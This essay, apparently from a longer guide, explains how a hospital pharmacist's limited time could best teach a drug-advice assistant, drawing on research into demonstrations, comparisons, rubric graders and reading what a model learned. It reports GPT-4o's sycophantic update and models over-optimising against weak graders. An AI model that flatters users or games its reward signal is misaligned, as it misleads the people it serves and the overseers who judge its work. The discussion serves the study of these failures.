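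The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says these clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that all these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had written in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

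OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

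Doctors' clicks could mislead a hospital in the same way. A doctor in a hurry may prefer "yes, with monitoring" to an answer that requires a new prescription, and may never learn that the advice was dangerous. The hospital should use the clicks to choose which answers the pharmacist reviews, and train the model on her ratings. If she feels a new version is worse but can't yet say why, the team should delay the release and have her compare more of its answers with the old version's.

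## Dividing an expert's time between the three

A hospital that doesn't want to train on doctors' clicks needs the pharmacist's own judgement, and her time is limited. The best way to divide it between writing answers, correcting searches and rating drafts depends on how long each task takes and how much the model learns from it.

### The price of an hour

AI companies now hire professionals in many fields to teach their models. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the recruiter Mercor put the average pay at $105 an hour. Generalists who look for errors in AI search results earned $50, and one listing offered psychiatry experts up to $350. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters have also advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

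Advertised rates tend to reflect the top of the market, so Mercor's average is a better figure for planning, although it comes from a company that wants applicants. A hospital already pays its pharmacist a salary, so an hour of her time may cost it less than $105 in cash, but she can't work on the wards during that hour.

### Measured times for producing and judging

The best measurements of both kinds of work come from OpenAI. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and industrial engineering. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and drew the tasks from their own work. On the 220 tasks the researchers used to test AI models, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to produce the work and 109 minutes to judge a model's version. At the median wages the researchers used,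 that time costs $361 and $86. At Mercor's average rate, it would cost about $707 and $191.

The first figure is less reliable than the second, because professionals reported how long their own tasks had taken and colleagues checked the estimates, while software logged the grading time. The paper also gives a different average for producing the same 220 tasks, about nine and a half hours. Grading therefore took between a fifth and just over a quarter as long as producing, depending on which average is used.

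Judging takes less time mainly because someone else has already gathered the material, chosen an approach and written it up. A judge can also stop reading a bad draft early. The pharmacist can reject a draft as soon as she reads that the patient should take both drugs and watch for muscle pain, but she has to read an acceptable draft to the end. She should also be able to judge further drafts on the same question faster, because she already knows the case.

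### When judging saves nothing

One reason to judge a draft is to avoid writing the answer. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time when a professional reviews one model draft and does the task herself if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × production time

Here w is the share of drafts that graders preferred to the professional's own work. For GPT-4o, w was 12.5%, so the expected time was about 1 + 109 + 354 = 464 minutes, an hour longer than doing the task without it. For GPT-5, w was 39%, which reduced the time to about 360 minutes. The break-even point is roughly the review time divided by the production time, or 27%. If the pharmacist would accept fewer than about one draft in four, writing the answer from scratch is faster. The formula slightly understates the model's usefulness, because she could often repair a draft instead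 of starting again. Models have also improved since GPT-5, so reviewing first probably saves time more often now. But the calculation leaves out the harm from dangerous mistakes the reviewer misses, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic.

Judging also takes longer when one opinion isn't enough. Pairs of professionals who graded the same GDPval work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement. Three people graded each piece, and at 109 minutes each, they would need 327 minutes, about 80% of the time it took to produce the work. The researchers also built an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time but did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model and favoured similar work.

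Some answers can't be checked without doing the task again. If the assistant reports that two of a patient's drugs interact and quotes the reference, the pharmacist has one sentence to verify. But if it reports that none of a patient's twelve drugs interact, she has to check 66 pairs, however well written the draft is. She would also have to redo a dose calculation that shows no working, or a literature review presented as complete. In such cases she may as well produce the answer herself and keep it as a demonstration. She could also ask the assistant to cite a source for every pair of drugs, so that she can check some of the work instead of redoing it.

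### Why simple checks suit reinforcement learning

A second argument for judging concerns what a model can learn from it. Developers can train a language model directly on comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation, or first train a reward model on them and use it to score new drafts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the second method usually works better, even though a reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it.

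Under ideal conditions, training a model directly on people's choices provably produces the same model as training a reward model on those choices and then applying reinforcement learning. Direct training scores each output by the logarithm of its probability and finds the probabilities p that best explain the choices. A reward model that can express exactly the same scores will learn r = log p. Reinforcement learning with a term that encourages variety then makes each output's probability proportional to exp(r), which equals p.

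Their experiments came out differently. The researchers trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting point and training formula for both routes. On the second route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new comparison. With GPT-4o as judge, the resulting model's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the model trained on the first route. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the human comparisons.

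After testing several other explanations, they favour the one that outputs can be easier to check than to generate. A good summary, for example, may be hard to write but easy to recognise. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among ways of writing that do well under simple rules, while direct training has to find the right one among all ways of writing. The evidence for this is that reward models much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked out good ones about as well as reward models as large as that model.

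The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when checking is as complex as generating, and the researchers tested this in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words, so that there was hardly any writing left to plan. The second route gained about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words and their order match a reference summary. A perfect checker would need to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. The second route gained nothing, although a little more direct training still raised the score, so there was room to improve.

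The pharmacist faces both kinds of check. "Tells the doctor to stop the simvastatin or change the antibiotic" is a short rule that covers thousands of possible answers, so it suits reinforcement learning. "Recommends the antibiotic on our list for this infection" depends on the list, which belongs in the documents the assistant searches, so that it can read the entries instead of learning them by trial and error.

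However, Swamy and colleagues consider how complex a check is for a model to learn, while GDPval measures how long it takes a person. The two can differ, since an experienced pharmacist may sense within seconds that a prescription is wrong, for reasons a model couldn't learn from a few hundred of her verdicts. Swamy and colleagues' evidence also comes from one task and small models, so it supports a rule of thumb better than it supports a forecast of what the pharmacist's comparisons will achieve.

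### The best split at small and large budgets

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving primary-school mathematics problems. Most used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, and all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The models learned first from the demonstrations and then from the comparisons, without a reward model.

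With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mix worked best, often with about three comparisons for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the budget's size. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations was a mistake, especially in mathematics. The untrained models often gave a bare answer without steps, and training on comparisons penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. With 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the model wrote longer answers, but many rambled. Replacing a tenth of the comparisons with demonstrations taught it the step-by-step format, and the remaining comparisons then became useful. The researchers call this a cold-start problem and report improvements of 15–20% on analytical tests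 from devoting less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations.

For these results, the researchers assumed that both kinds of example cost the same. They then varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. Their own mathematics data came from GPT-4o and cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, about two to one. For human work, they used earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. At most of these prices, it was best to begin with some demonstrations and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

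None of these prices is close to an expert's. At $105 an hour, $0.67 buys 23 seconds. The pharmacist's budget will almost certainly stay in the range where demonstrations did best. Demonstrations also did better in the DITTO experiment, where four emails taught a model more than 500 comparisons did. But the models in *Balancing the Budget* had no earlier training in answering questions, whereas a hospital's assistant has had plenty. It therefore needs demonstrations mainly for things it doesn't already do, such as laying out a warning the hospital's way.

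### A grader that learns from critiques

An expert who has time for only a few hundred judgements can try to get a model to imitate them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how well this works. The model, which they call a proxy, scores thousands of outputs during reinforcement learning, while the expert reads only a small share.

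AI models took the place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert for Qwen3-8B, which learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert for Claude Haiku 4.5, which learned to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it out of 100. The proxy grader was a copy of the model in training, so it was much weaker than the expert.

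The researchers first trained each model on the expert's own scores, on the order of 100,000 of them. After this training, the expert scored the stories 39 points higher and the research plans 18 points higher. The researchers treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured every method that needed less expert input by the share of the gains it recovered.

One group of methods changed only the grader's prompt. The main version worked as a loop:

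1. The current model writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample.
2. A strong model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric for the grader. The researchers produce 10 or 20 such rubrics, test them on several hundred outputs that the expert has scored, and combine the best three.
3. The model trains against the grader's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If the average hasn't clearly fallen, training continues from step 3. If it has, the model has begun to over-optimise, and the loop returns to step 1 for new critiques and a new rubric.

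In the other methods, the researchers fine-tuned the grader to imitate the expert's critiques and scores. These graders were harder to exploit, so the researchers updated them with new critiques at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

| Grader | Share of the gain recovered, Qwen3-8B | Share of the gain recovered, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
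| Rubrics based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned on smaller batches of critiques | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on larger batches of critiques | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuned graders recovered the full gain with a tenth of the expert samples for Haiku 4.5 and a third for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest batches recovered about 80% with up to 20 times fewer samples. Rubrics needed 30 to 50 times fewer samples than direct training but recovered only about a third of the gain, and they brought little improvement after the first update. For Haiku 4.5, they did no better than the original instructions, perhaps because most of a general rubric is redundant for a capable grader.

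A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the larger batches, began to fail within 200 steps of every update, while graders trained on full critiques held up much better. A grader trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. The pharmacist can therefore spend her time writing critiques and leave out the scores.

It made no measurable difference whether the expert critiqued random outputs, those on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which the grader's scores differed most from the expert's. This test covered only how to select examples for the grader's prompt, but it suggests that an elaborate system for choosing drafts isn't worth building first.

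Even "fewer samples" can be a lot of work for a human expert. The smallest fine-tuned grader started from 3,000 critiques and received another 1,500 at each update. At 15 minutes each, the first batch alone would take 750 hours and cost $78,750. Using smaller batches to save money doesn't work, because fine-tuning on too few critiques at first made the Qwen3-8B grader agree less with the expert. The rubric method also used about 3,000 expert samples in the Qwen3-8B experiment, but most of them were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Writing one rubric took only ten critiques.

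A hospital can use the same loop, but with the strongest grader it can get. Ye and Benton deliberately used a weak one, to imitate a future in which models are more capable than their supervisors. The hospital can give its grader a rubric and use the pharmacist's judgements to find out where the grader goes wrong. An engineer can test many candidate rubrics on the same set of drafts without asking the pharmacist for more ratings. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 samples to measure agreement cleanly, so sixty drafts would be enough to spot a bad rubric but not to tell which of two good ones is better. The study's numbers may not carry over to a hospital, because the study covered just two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a model's critiques are probably more uniform than a tired professional's.

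### What 100 hours buys

At $105 an hour, 100 hours of an expert's time costs $10,500. Suppose the pharmacist needs 60 minutes to write and check an answer, 10 to correct a search and 15 to compare two drafts. One lesson then costs $105, $17.50 or $26.25, respectively. The table shows how many lessons of each kind she could give if she spent all her time on that kind, first with these assumed times and then with times from studies.

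| Lesson | Assumed time | Number in 100 hours | Time in a study | Number in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 60 minutes | 100 | 404 minutes (GDPval) | 14 |
| Search correction | 10 minutes | 600 | 28 minutes per question (DRACULA) | 211 questions |
| Comparison | 15 minutes | 400 | 109 minutes (GDPval) | 55 |

The DRACULA figure is the roughly 450 hours its nineteen researchers spent, divided by their 950 questions. That time includes reading the reports, and each question yielded about 14 choices of next steps and judgements of the results. Choosing next steps differs from repairing a query or marking a passage, so ten minutes for a single correction is still a guess.

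The measured times barely change the balance between answers and comparisons. An answer takes four times as long as a comparison under the assumptions and 3.7 times as long in GDPval. The totals fall by a factor of about seven, because GDPval's tasks were whole pieces of professional work, such as plans and spreadsheets. A question about two drugs will take much closer to the assumed time, but a review of a complicated patient's medicines may take closer to the time in GDPval. The pharmacist should time herself on ten lessons of each kind before anyone sets the budget.

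Counts alone can't decide how to divide an expert's time, because a written answer teaches more than a comparison. At the assumed times, DITTO's four emails would take four hours, and the 500 comparisons that failed to match them would take 125. Search corrections look like a good use of time. In the FITS data, each correction improved one of the two bots less than each supplied answer did, but if a correction takes a sixth of the time, corrections would have improved that bot about four times as much per hour. This estimate has all the faults of the FITS comparison, and the corrections came from crowdworkers, not experts, so it justifies little more than a trial.

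### A mixed plan

With the assumed times, the pharmacist could divide her 100 hours like this:

| Work | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the assistant's drafts and record which step failed | 5 | 20 diagnosed drafts |
| Write answers where the assistant needs a new format or way of reasoning | 30 | 30 demonstrations |
| Correct queries, sources and passages | 20 | 120 corrections |
| Write a rubric and test it on real drafts | 15 | 1 rubric for drug interaction questions |
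| Critique drafts that the automated grader marks wrongly | 15 | 60 critiques |
| Compare old and new versions without knowing which is which | 15 | 60 comparisons |

No experiment has tested this exact split. The demonstrations get the largest share because they did best at small budgets, and thirty are enough to cover the main kinds of question while leaving time for a colleague's corrections. A model can also draft rubric criteria from them. The sixty comparisons are meant to catch over-optimisation, so she should spread them over several rounds. They would add little as training data.

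The expert should use what she learns in the first five hours to decide how to spend the next fifty. If 15 of the 20 drafts fail because the assistant found the wrong page, she should move most of the writing time to search corrections. If the assistant finds the right page but gives advice that contradicts it, more search corrections won't help, and she should write answers that start from the passage. If the drafts are sound but badly organised, a few demonstrations in the context may be enough, and she can keep the remaining hours for the next problem.

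Longer tasks need a different plan. At GDPval's times, the pharmacist could write four answers in 30 hours and make eight comparisons in 15 hours. Four answers can go into the assistant's context as examples, but eight comparisons can detect only a very large change. She should therefore break the work into parts she can check quickly, such as the list of interactions, the doses and the final recommendation, and spend more of her time on the rubric.

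### How a rubric changes the sum

Every other lesson in the plan costs the same each time she gives it. A rubric costs a lot once, and a program can then apply it to any number of drafts. She still has to check some of its marks by hand. If the rubric takes W minutes to write and test, marking one draft by hand takes t minutes, and she rechecks a share a of the program's marks, the rubric saves time once the number of drafts N is large enough:

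N > W / (t × (1 − a))

If an expert spends 15 hours writing and testing a rubric, would otherwise spend 15 minutes grading each draft, and rechecks a tenth of the marks, the rubric would save more time than it took to make after 67 drafts. At GDPval's 109 minutes per draft, it would do so after ten.

Reinforcement learning goes far beyond either number, since a run with 2,000 questions and eight drafts for each needs 16,000 marks. Marking by hand at 15 minutes per draft would take 4,000 hours and cost $420,000. In the mixed plan, the rubric and the critiques of its mistakes take 30 hours and cost $3,150, or about 20 cents of expert time per draft. The expert could no longer recheck a tenth of the marks, because 1,600 drafts would take 400 hours. Sixty critiques cover less than 0.4% of the 16,000 drafts, so the price is low partly because the plan relies on the grader for nearly all of them.

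The sum also depends on how many questions one rubric covers. If the pharmacist spends 45 minutes writing separate criteria for each question, 15 hours gives her 20 rubrics. Each still saves time when the model writes eight drafts, because marking those by hand would take two hours, but 20 questions are too few to train on. One rubric for all interaction questions covers far more but misses what is special about each case. Ye and Benton's results favour a general rubric, since a single one for all the stories recovered up to 35% of the gain, while separate rubrics for each story topic achieved very little. However, those separate rubrics rested on only two to six critiques each, and stories have no equivalent of a lethal drug combination. For the pharmacist, a sensible compromise is one general rubric with extra criteria for the few combinations where a mistake could kill a patient.

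## Checking what the model has learned

However the pharmacist divides her hours, she needs to check what the model has learned. The assistant may answer the simvastatin question correctly because it has learned the right rule, or because it now tells every patient on an antibiotic to stop their statin. How easily she can tell the difference depends partly on where the lesson is stored.

### Five places for a lesson

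The table runs from the place that is easiest to read to the one that is hardest.

| Place | What the pharmacist can read | What reading doesn't tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or note in the context | The whole lesson, such as "Never combine simvastatin with clarithromycin" | Whether the model follows it |
| Rubric | Every criterion and its weight | Which kind of answer ends up with the highest total |
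| Set of corrected searches | Each query, source and passage she chose | What general habit the corrections add up to |
| Reward model | The score of any draft she submits | Why the draft got that score |
| The assistant's own weights | Only the answers | Whether her lessons or earlier training produced them |

A rubric is harder to interpret than a note because its effect depends on the total score across all its criteria. In the earlier example, adding two sensible criteria made the dangerous draft outscore the safe one, and she could not have predicted this from any single line of the rubric. A colleague could read all 120 of her corrected searches and still not know whether she always prefers the hospital's reference or prefers it only when it is the most recent source.

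A reward model is opaque, but an engineer can test it by changing one sentence of a draft and seeing how the score changes. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the features that raise or lower its score. Without such a search, developers don't know whether the model rewards honesty or flattery. The assistant's own weights are even harder to interpret, because every answer combines what the expert taught with everything the model learned before.

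When a rubric supplies the scores for reinforcement learning, people can still read the rubric, but the learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights. Reading the rubric therefore shows what training rewarded, but not what the model learned.

### Reading a rule and following it

A clear rule in a model's context may have no effect. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models the same short lists of written principles and asked them to choose between pairs of answers. The principles described the reverse of people's actual preferences, so a model had to go against its usual judgement to follow them. GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed preferences 66% of the time, compared with 27% without the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance. Reading the lists would not have revealed this difference. Both models are old, and newer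 ones probably follow such instructions better, but a hospital still has to test its own model.

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, found a milder form of the problem when it gave human raters and a language model the same rubric for grading machine-learning work. The model often missed technical flaws that a person would catch, and it graded too generously.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the rule either. When Findeis and colleagues switched back to people's actual preferences, GPT-4o matched those preferences about as well without the written principles as with them. The pharmacist can test a note by deleting it and asking the same question several more times. If the answers stay the same, the note isn't what makes them right. If the lesson was trained into the model's weights, an engineer has to put the same question to the version from before that training.

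### Demski's proposal for a feedback tool

A good tool would let the expert check a lesson before the model adopts it. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, outlined one in 2024 for experts in his own field. It would work like this:

1. The expert highlights a faulty passage in the model's answer.
2. The tool offers several corrections, and she picks one or writes her own.
3. The model proposes general rules that would catch the same fault in future. She again picks one or writes her own.
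4. The tool generates examples of what the rule would change, including effects she may not want. She revises the rule until the examples look right, and only then accepts it.

Suppose the pharmacist highlights the advice to watch for muscle pain and chooses "stop the simvastatin during the course" as the correction. The model proposes the rule "Stop the statin whenever a doctor prescribes clarithromycin". In the preview, the assistant also tells a patient on pravastatin to stop, although some patients can keep taking that statin at a limited dose. The pharmacist narrows the rule to simvastatin before any doctor sees the mistake.

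Demski thought thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons conveyed far too little for this kind of teaching. When he asked models for papers on a niche topic, they usually invented plausible references. He wanted to correct that particular list and have the model remember the correction, which a click can't do. He also objected that with these buttons, the model learns to please its users instead of being steered by them. Databricks objects on engineering grounds that an assistant has many parts and a thumbs-down doesn't show which of them to adjust.

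Demski's case for the preview rests partly on his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Whenever he discussed AI alignment with it, Claude offered Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution to whatever problem came up. Demski believed that Anthropic had only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself, and that the model had generalised from knowing the method to promoting it. This is one person's impression, mostly from conversations with versions before Claude 3, and he wasn't sure of the cause. Claude might have learned that people defend their own background, or that anyone who explains an idea at length probably likes it. But the example shows the kind of side effect that nobody would find by rereading the training material.

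Demski offered the tool as a simple idea and reported no test of it. The preview would be most reliable for rules that stay in the context, because the tool can add the rule, run the assistant and show what it writes. If the lesson will be trained into the weights, the preview is only a forecast. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can use a fact well in context and still fail to use it after fine-tuning.

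### Comments kept as readable guidance

Some products already store experts' comments as text and apply them to later questions. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes how the company's Knowledge Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about a customer's documents, does this. In one example, the assistant recommends a date function called weekofyear(). The function exists in several kinds of database but not in PostgreSQL, which these users prefer. An expert comments that the answer should be compatible with PostgreSQL, and the software saves the comment. When someone later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the software retrieves the comment, adjusts the search query and produces an answer for PostgreSQL.

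This requires the software to decide which questions a comment applies to, which Databricks calls scoping. The PostgreSQL comment should affect every database question but not a question about which charting program to use. The software also has to decide which part of the system to change, which the company calls assignment. Here both the search query and the written answer had to change.

Databricks tested the assistant on questions about Databricks documentation. The company started from a list of expectations an expert might have, wrote short comments based on them, and had language models judge the answers to new questions. With 32 comments, the score for meeting the expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. A separate score for covering the facts in a reference answer rose by 12 percentage points, so the comments didn't improve style at the expense of content.

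There seems to be no independent test of the method. The company built the product, wrote the comments and scored the answers against the same expectations that the comments came from. The results suggest that the assistant can apply a clearly stated wish to new questions. They are weaker evidence that it can learn from a busy pharmacist's comments, which may be vague or contradict what she wrote a month earlier. The account also quotes a customer who reports a 40% increase in answer accuracy, but doesn't explain how the customer measured this.

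A related method, MemAlign, teaches automated judges. According to MLflow, the software toolkit that includes it, a language model turns the expert's comments into general guidelines, and the system also keeps notable examples, especially ones the judge got wrong. For each new answer, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most relevant examples. Keeping both makes it easier to check what the judge has learned, because the expert can compare a guideline with the cases behind it and see whether it is too broad. Databricks has since tried MemAlign on agents, and notes that a memory must separate one user's preferences from knowledge the whole organisation shares. In a hospital, a doctor's wish for short answers should affect only that doctor, while the pharmacist's warning about simvastatin should reach everyone.

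Stored comments also make failures easier to trace. If the assistant gives dangerous advice despite the pharmacist's comment, an engineer can check whether the comment was in the context at the time. If it was missing, the scoping failed. Otherwise, the model either didn't use the comment or misinterpreted it, and she can try clearer wording.

### Judging rules and judging examples

An expert who can both correct individual answers and approve general rules must decide how to divide her time between them. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, studied this choice for text classifiers on six tasks, including detecting spam, telling positive reviews from negative ones, and sorting news by topic.

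INTERVAL starts with 20 labelled examples per category. It picks a text that is hard for the classifier, asks the expert for its category, and then looks for rules that fit the text and cover at least 100 others. One news story, in the category "World", began with India's prime minister commenting on the international environment for the country's development. The system proposed three rules for it. The expert accepted "prime minister" and "about politics" as signs of world news and rejected "international", which also appears in business stories. Each accepted rule labels every text it covers, so one decision can produce hundreds of training examples, some of them wrong.

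With 100 questions to the expert, half about rules and half about examples, the classifiers reached an average F1 score of 82.8 out of 100, compared with 76.1 when asking only about examples and 78.2 when asking only about rules. INTERVAL needed ten questions to do as well as the examples-only method did with 100. Rules take longer to judge, but the mix was still worthwhile if judging a rule took up to 5.2 times as long as judging an example, on average. The limit ranged from twice as long for one task to nine times for another. Asking about as many as five rules per text worked slightly worse than asking about one or two, because the extra rules were less accurate or redundant.

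However, the researchers simulated the experts using the correct labels. The simulated expert accepted a rule if it was right for more than a set share of the texts it covered. A real expert can't calculate that share, so she has to guess how often "prime minister" appears outside world news, and she will sometimes guess wrong. In effect, the simulation gave its expert a perfect version of Demski's preview. The results are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what approving rules can achieve, and they support showing the expert a sample of the cases that a rule would change.

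Karamanolakis and colleagues analyzed rules that people had written for the same tasks and found that precision mattered more than coverage. A set of rules that applied to few texts but was usually right tended to train a better classifier than one that applied widely but made more mistakes. The finding may not transfer to an assistant that writes whole answers, but it fits the pharmacist's situation. A rule she is sure of about simvastatin and clarithromycin is safer than one about all statins and all antibiotics.

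### Recovering a lesson from old ratings

Many teams already have a pile of ratings without reasons. Findeis and colleagues wanted to recover the principles behind such ratings. They called the task Inverse Constitutional AI because it reverses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, or constitution. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the rater preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
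2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the software counts how often the principle picks the answer that the rater chose.
5. The software discards principles that mislead or rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

The lists that GPT-4o followed 66% of the time came from only 65 comparisons, and the researchers tested them on 65 others. When they used 324 comparisons to produce the lists and 324 to test them, agreement was 61%, compared with 34% for GPT-4o without principles. They also tried the method on two individual users, with 9 and 12 ratings each. Each user's principles helped a model reproduce that user's choices but not the other's. With so few ratings, the researchers had to test the principles on the choices that had produced them, so the results don't show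 whether the principles would predict new choices.

The method can reveal preferences that nobody meant to teach the model. In crowdsourced ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers, the "overly lengthy" answer won 57.1% of the comparisons to which that principle applied. In another dataset, AlpacaEval, the answer with a numbered list was preferred 73.4% of the time, although this principle applied to only about an eighth of the pairs.

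Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with people's choices and may not be the reasons for them. Several lists of principles can explain the same ratings equally well, and any short list simplifies how people decide. If the pharmacist's preferred drafts happen to be the longer ones, "choose the longer draft" may fit her ratings as well as "choose the draft that tells the doctor to stop the simvastatin". To separate these two principles, she needs to compare a long, dangerous draft with a short, safe one.

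Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start with numerical differences between answers rather than a language model's guesses about individual choices. For each pair of answers, software turns both into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers check each description on 300 other pairs and discard descriptions that don't fit. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

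This order lets an engineer check what the model could learn from a set of comparisons separately from what it did learn. If both drafts in every pair name the interaction, the pharmacist's choices can't show that naming it matters. The engineer can find such gaps before the pharmacist rates anything and generate drafts that differ on the missing points.

Across seven large datasets, the readable features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. In one dataset, where some raters had explained their choices, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched a feature present in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those that were absent. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with that of Findeis and colleagues on five datasets. Of 50 features from each method, 43 from the newer method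 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 from the older one, which tended to find broader principles.

The most alarming feature came from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained the harmful material the other had refused to provide. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. The change raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) and hardly affected results on other tests. A team that can identify an unwanted preference in its data may therefore be able to remove it and keep the rest of what the model learns.

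But a readable feature can still suggest the wrong explanation. In one dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these ratings might still mark down the topic even where it is relevant.

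A more serious limitation for a hospital is that the method may miss whether answers are correct, which largely determines a pharmacist's ratings. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and programming, because correctness might dominate people's choices there and the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture it. The method might therefore detect that the pharmacist prefers short warnings but miss that she prefers true ones. Her sixty comparisons are probably also too few to train the autoencoder.

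She could use the approach of Findeis and colleagues instead, but sixty comparisons are too few for that as well. If she draws up rules from 40 and tests them on the other 20, agreement on 13 of the 20 would be weak evidence, because coin flips would do at least that well 13% of the time. Recording her reason when she makes each choice is easier. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which features mattered as well as which option they prefer. Someone who says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape also implies that its weight didn't matter. The pharmacist could tick "wrong advice", "missing alternative" or "too long" with each rating, although experts can't always put their reasons into words.

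An expert's approval of a recovered rule doesn't prove that the rule is right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports two experiments in which about 450 online participants each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some of them saw three preferences that the system had inferred, such as a love of emotional depth, and could keep or remove each one. For the dilemmas, these edits made predictions of people's other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. For the films, the edits didn't improve accuracy, but participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included them. These participants were judging their own tastes, which they ought to know better than anyone. Another group, who could instead change the strength of each preference, did improve the film predictions, by 2.6 points.

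### Testing the simvastatin lesson

The pharmacist therefore has to test the rule on new questions. She should first write down the rule she meant to teach, before she sees any of the trained model's answers. A colleague who has read only her lessons then writes down the rule they seem to teach. If the two rules differ, the lessons are ambiguous, and the model may have learned either version.

Next, she lists other rules that fit every lesson and finds questions where they give different answers. Four rules would produce the right answer for simvastatin with clarithromycin. The table shows whether each would also mean stopping the statin in three other cases. Itraconazole is an antifungal drug that, unlike amoxicillin, strongly slows the breakdown of simvastatin.

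| Rule the model may have learned | Simvastatin with amoxicillin | Pravastatin with clarithromycin | Simvastatin with itraconazole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop simvastatin with clarithromycin only | No | No | No |
| Stop simvastatin with any antibiotic | Yes | No | No |
| Stop any statin with clarithromycin | No | Yes | No |
| Stop simvastatin with any drug that strongly slows its breakdown | No | No | Yes |

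Each rule gives a different row, so three questions are enough to tell the rules apart if the model is consistent. Because it may not be, an engineer should ask each question in at least five ways, with brand names in some and the antibiotic first in others, and repeat each wording. The engineer should also ask the version of the model from before the teaching. If that version already handled itraconazole correctly, the pharmacist can't credit her lessons with that answer.

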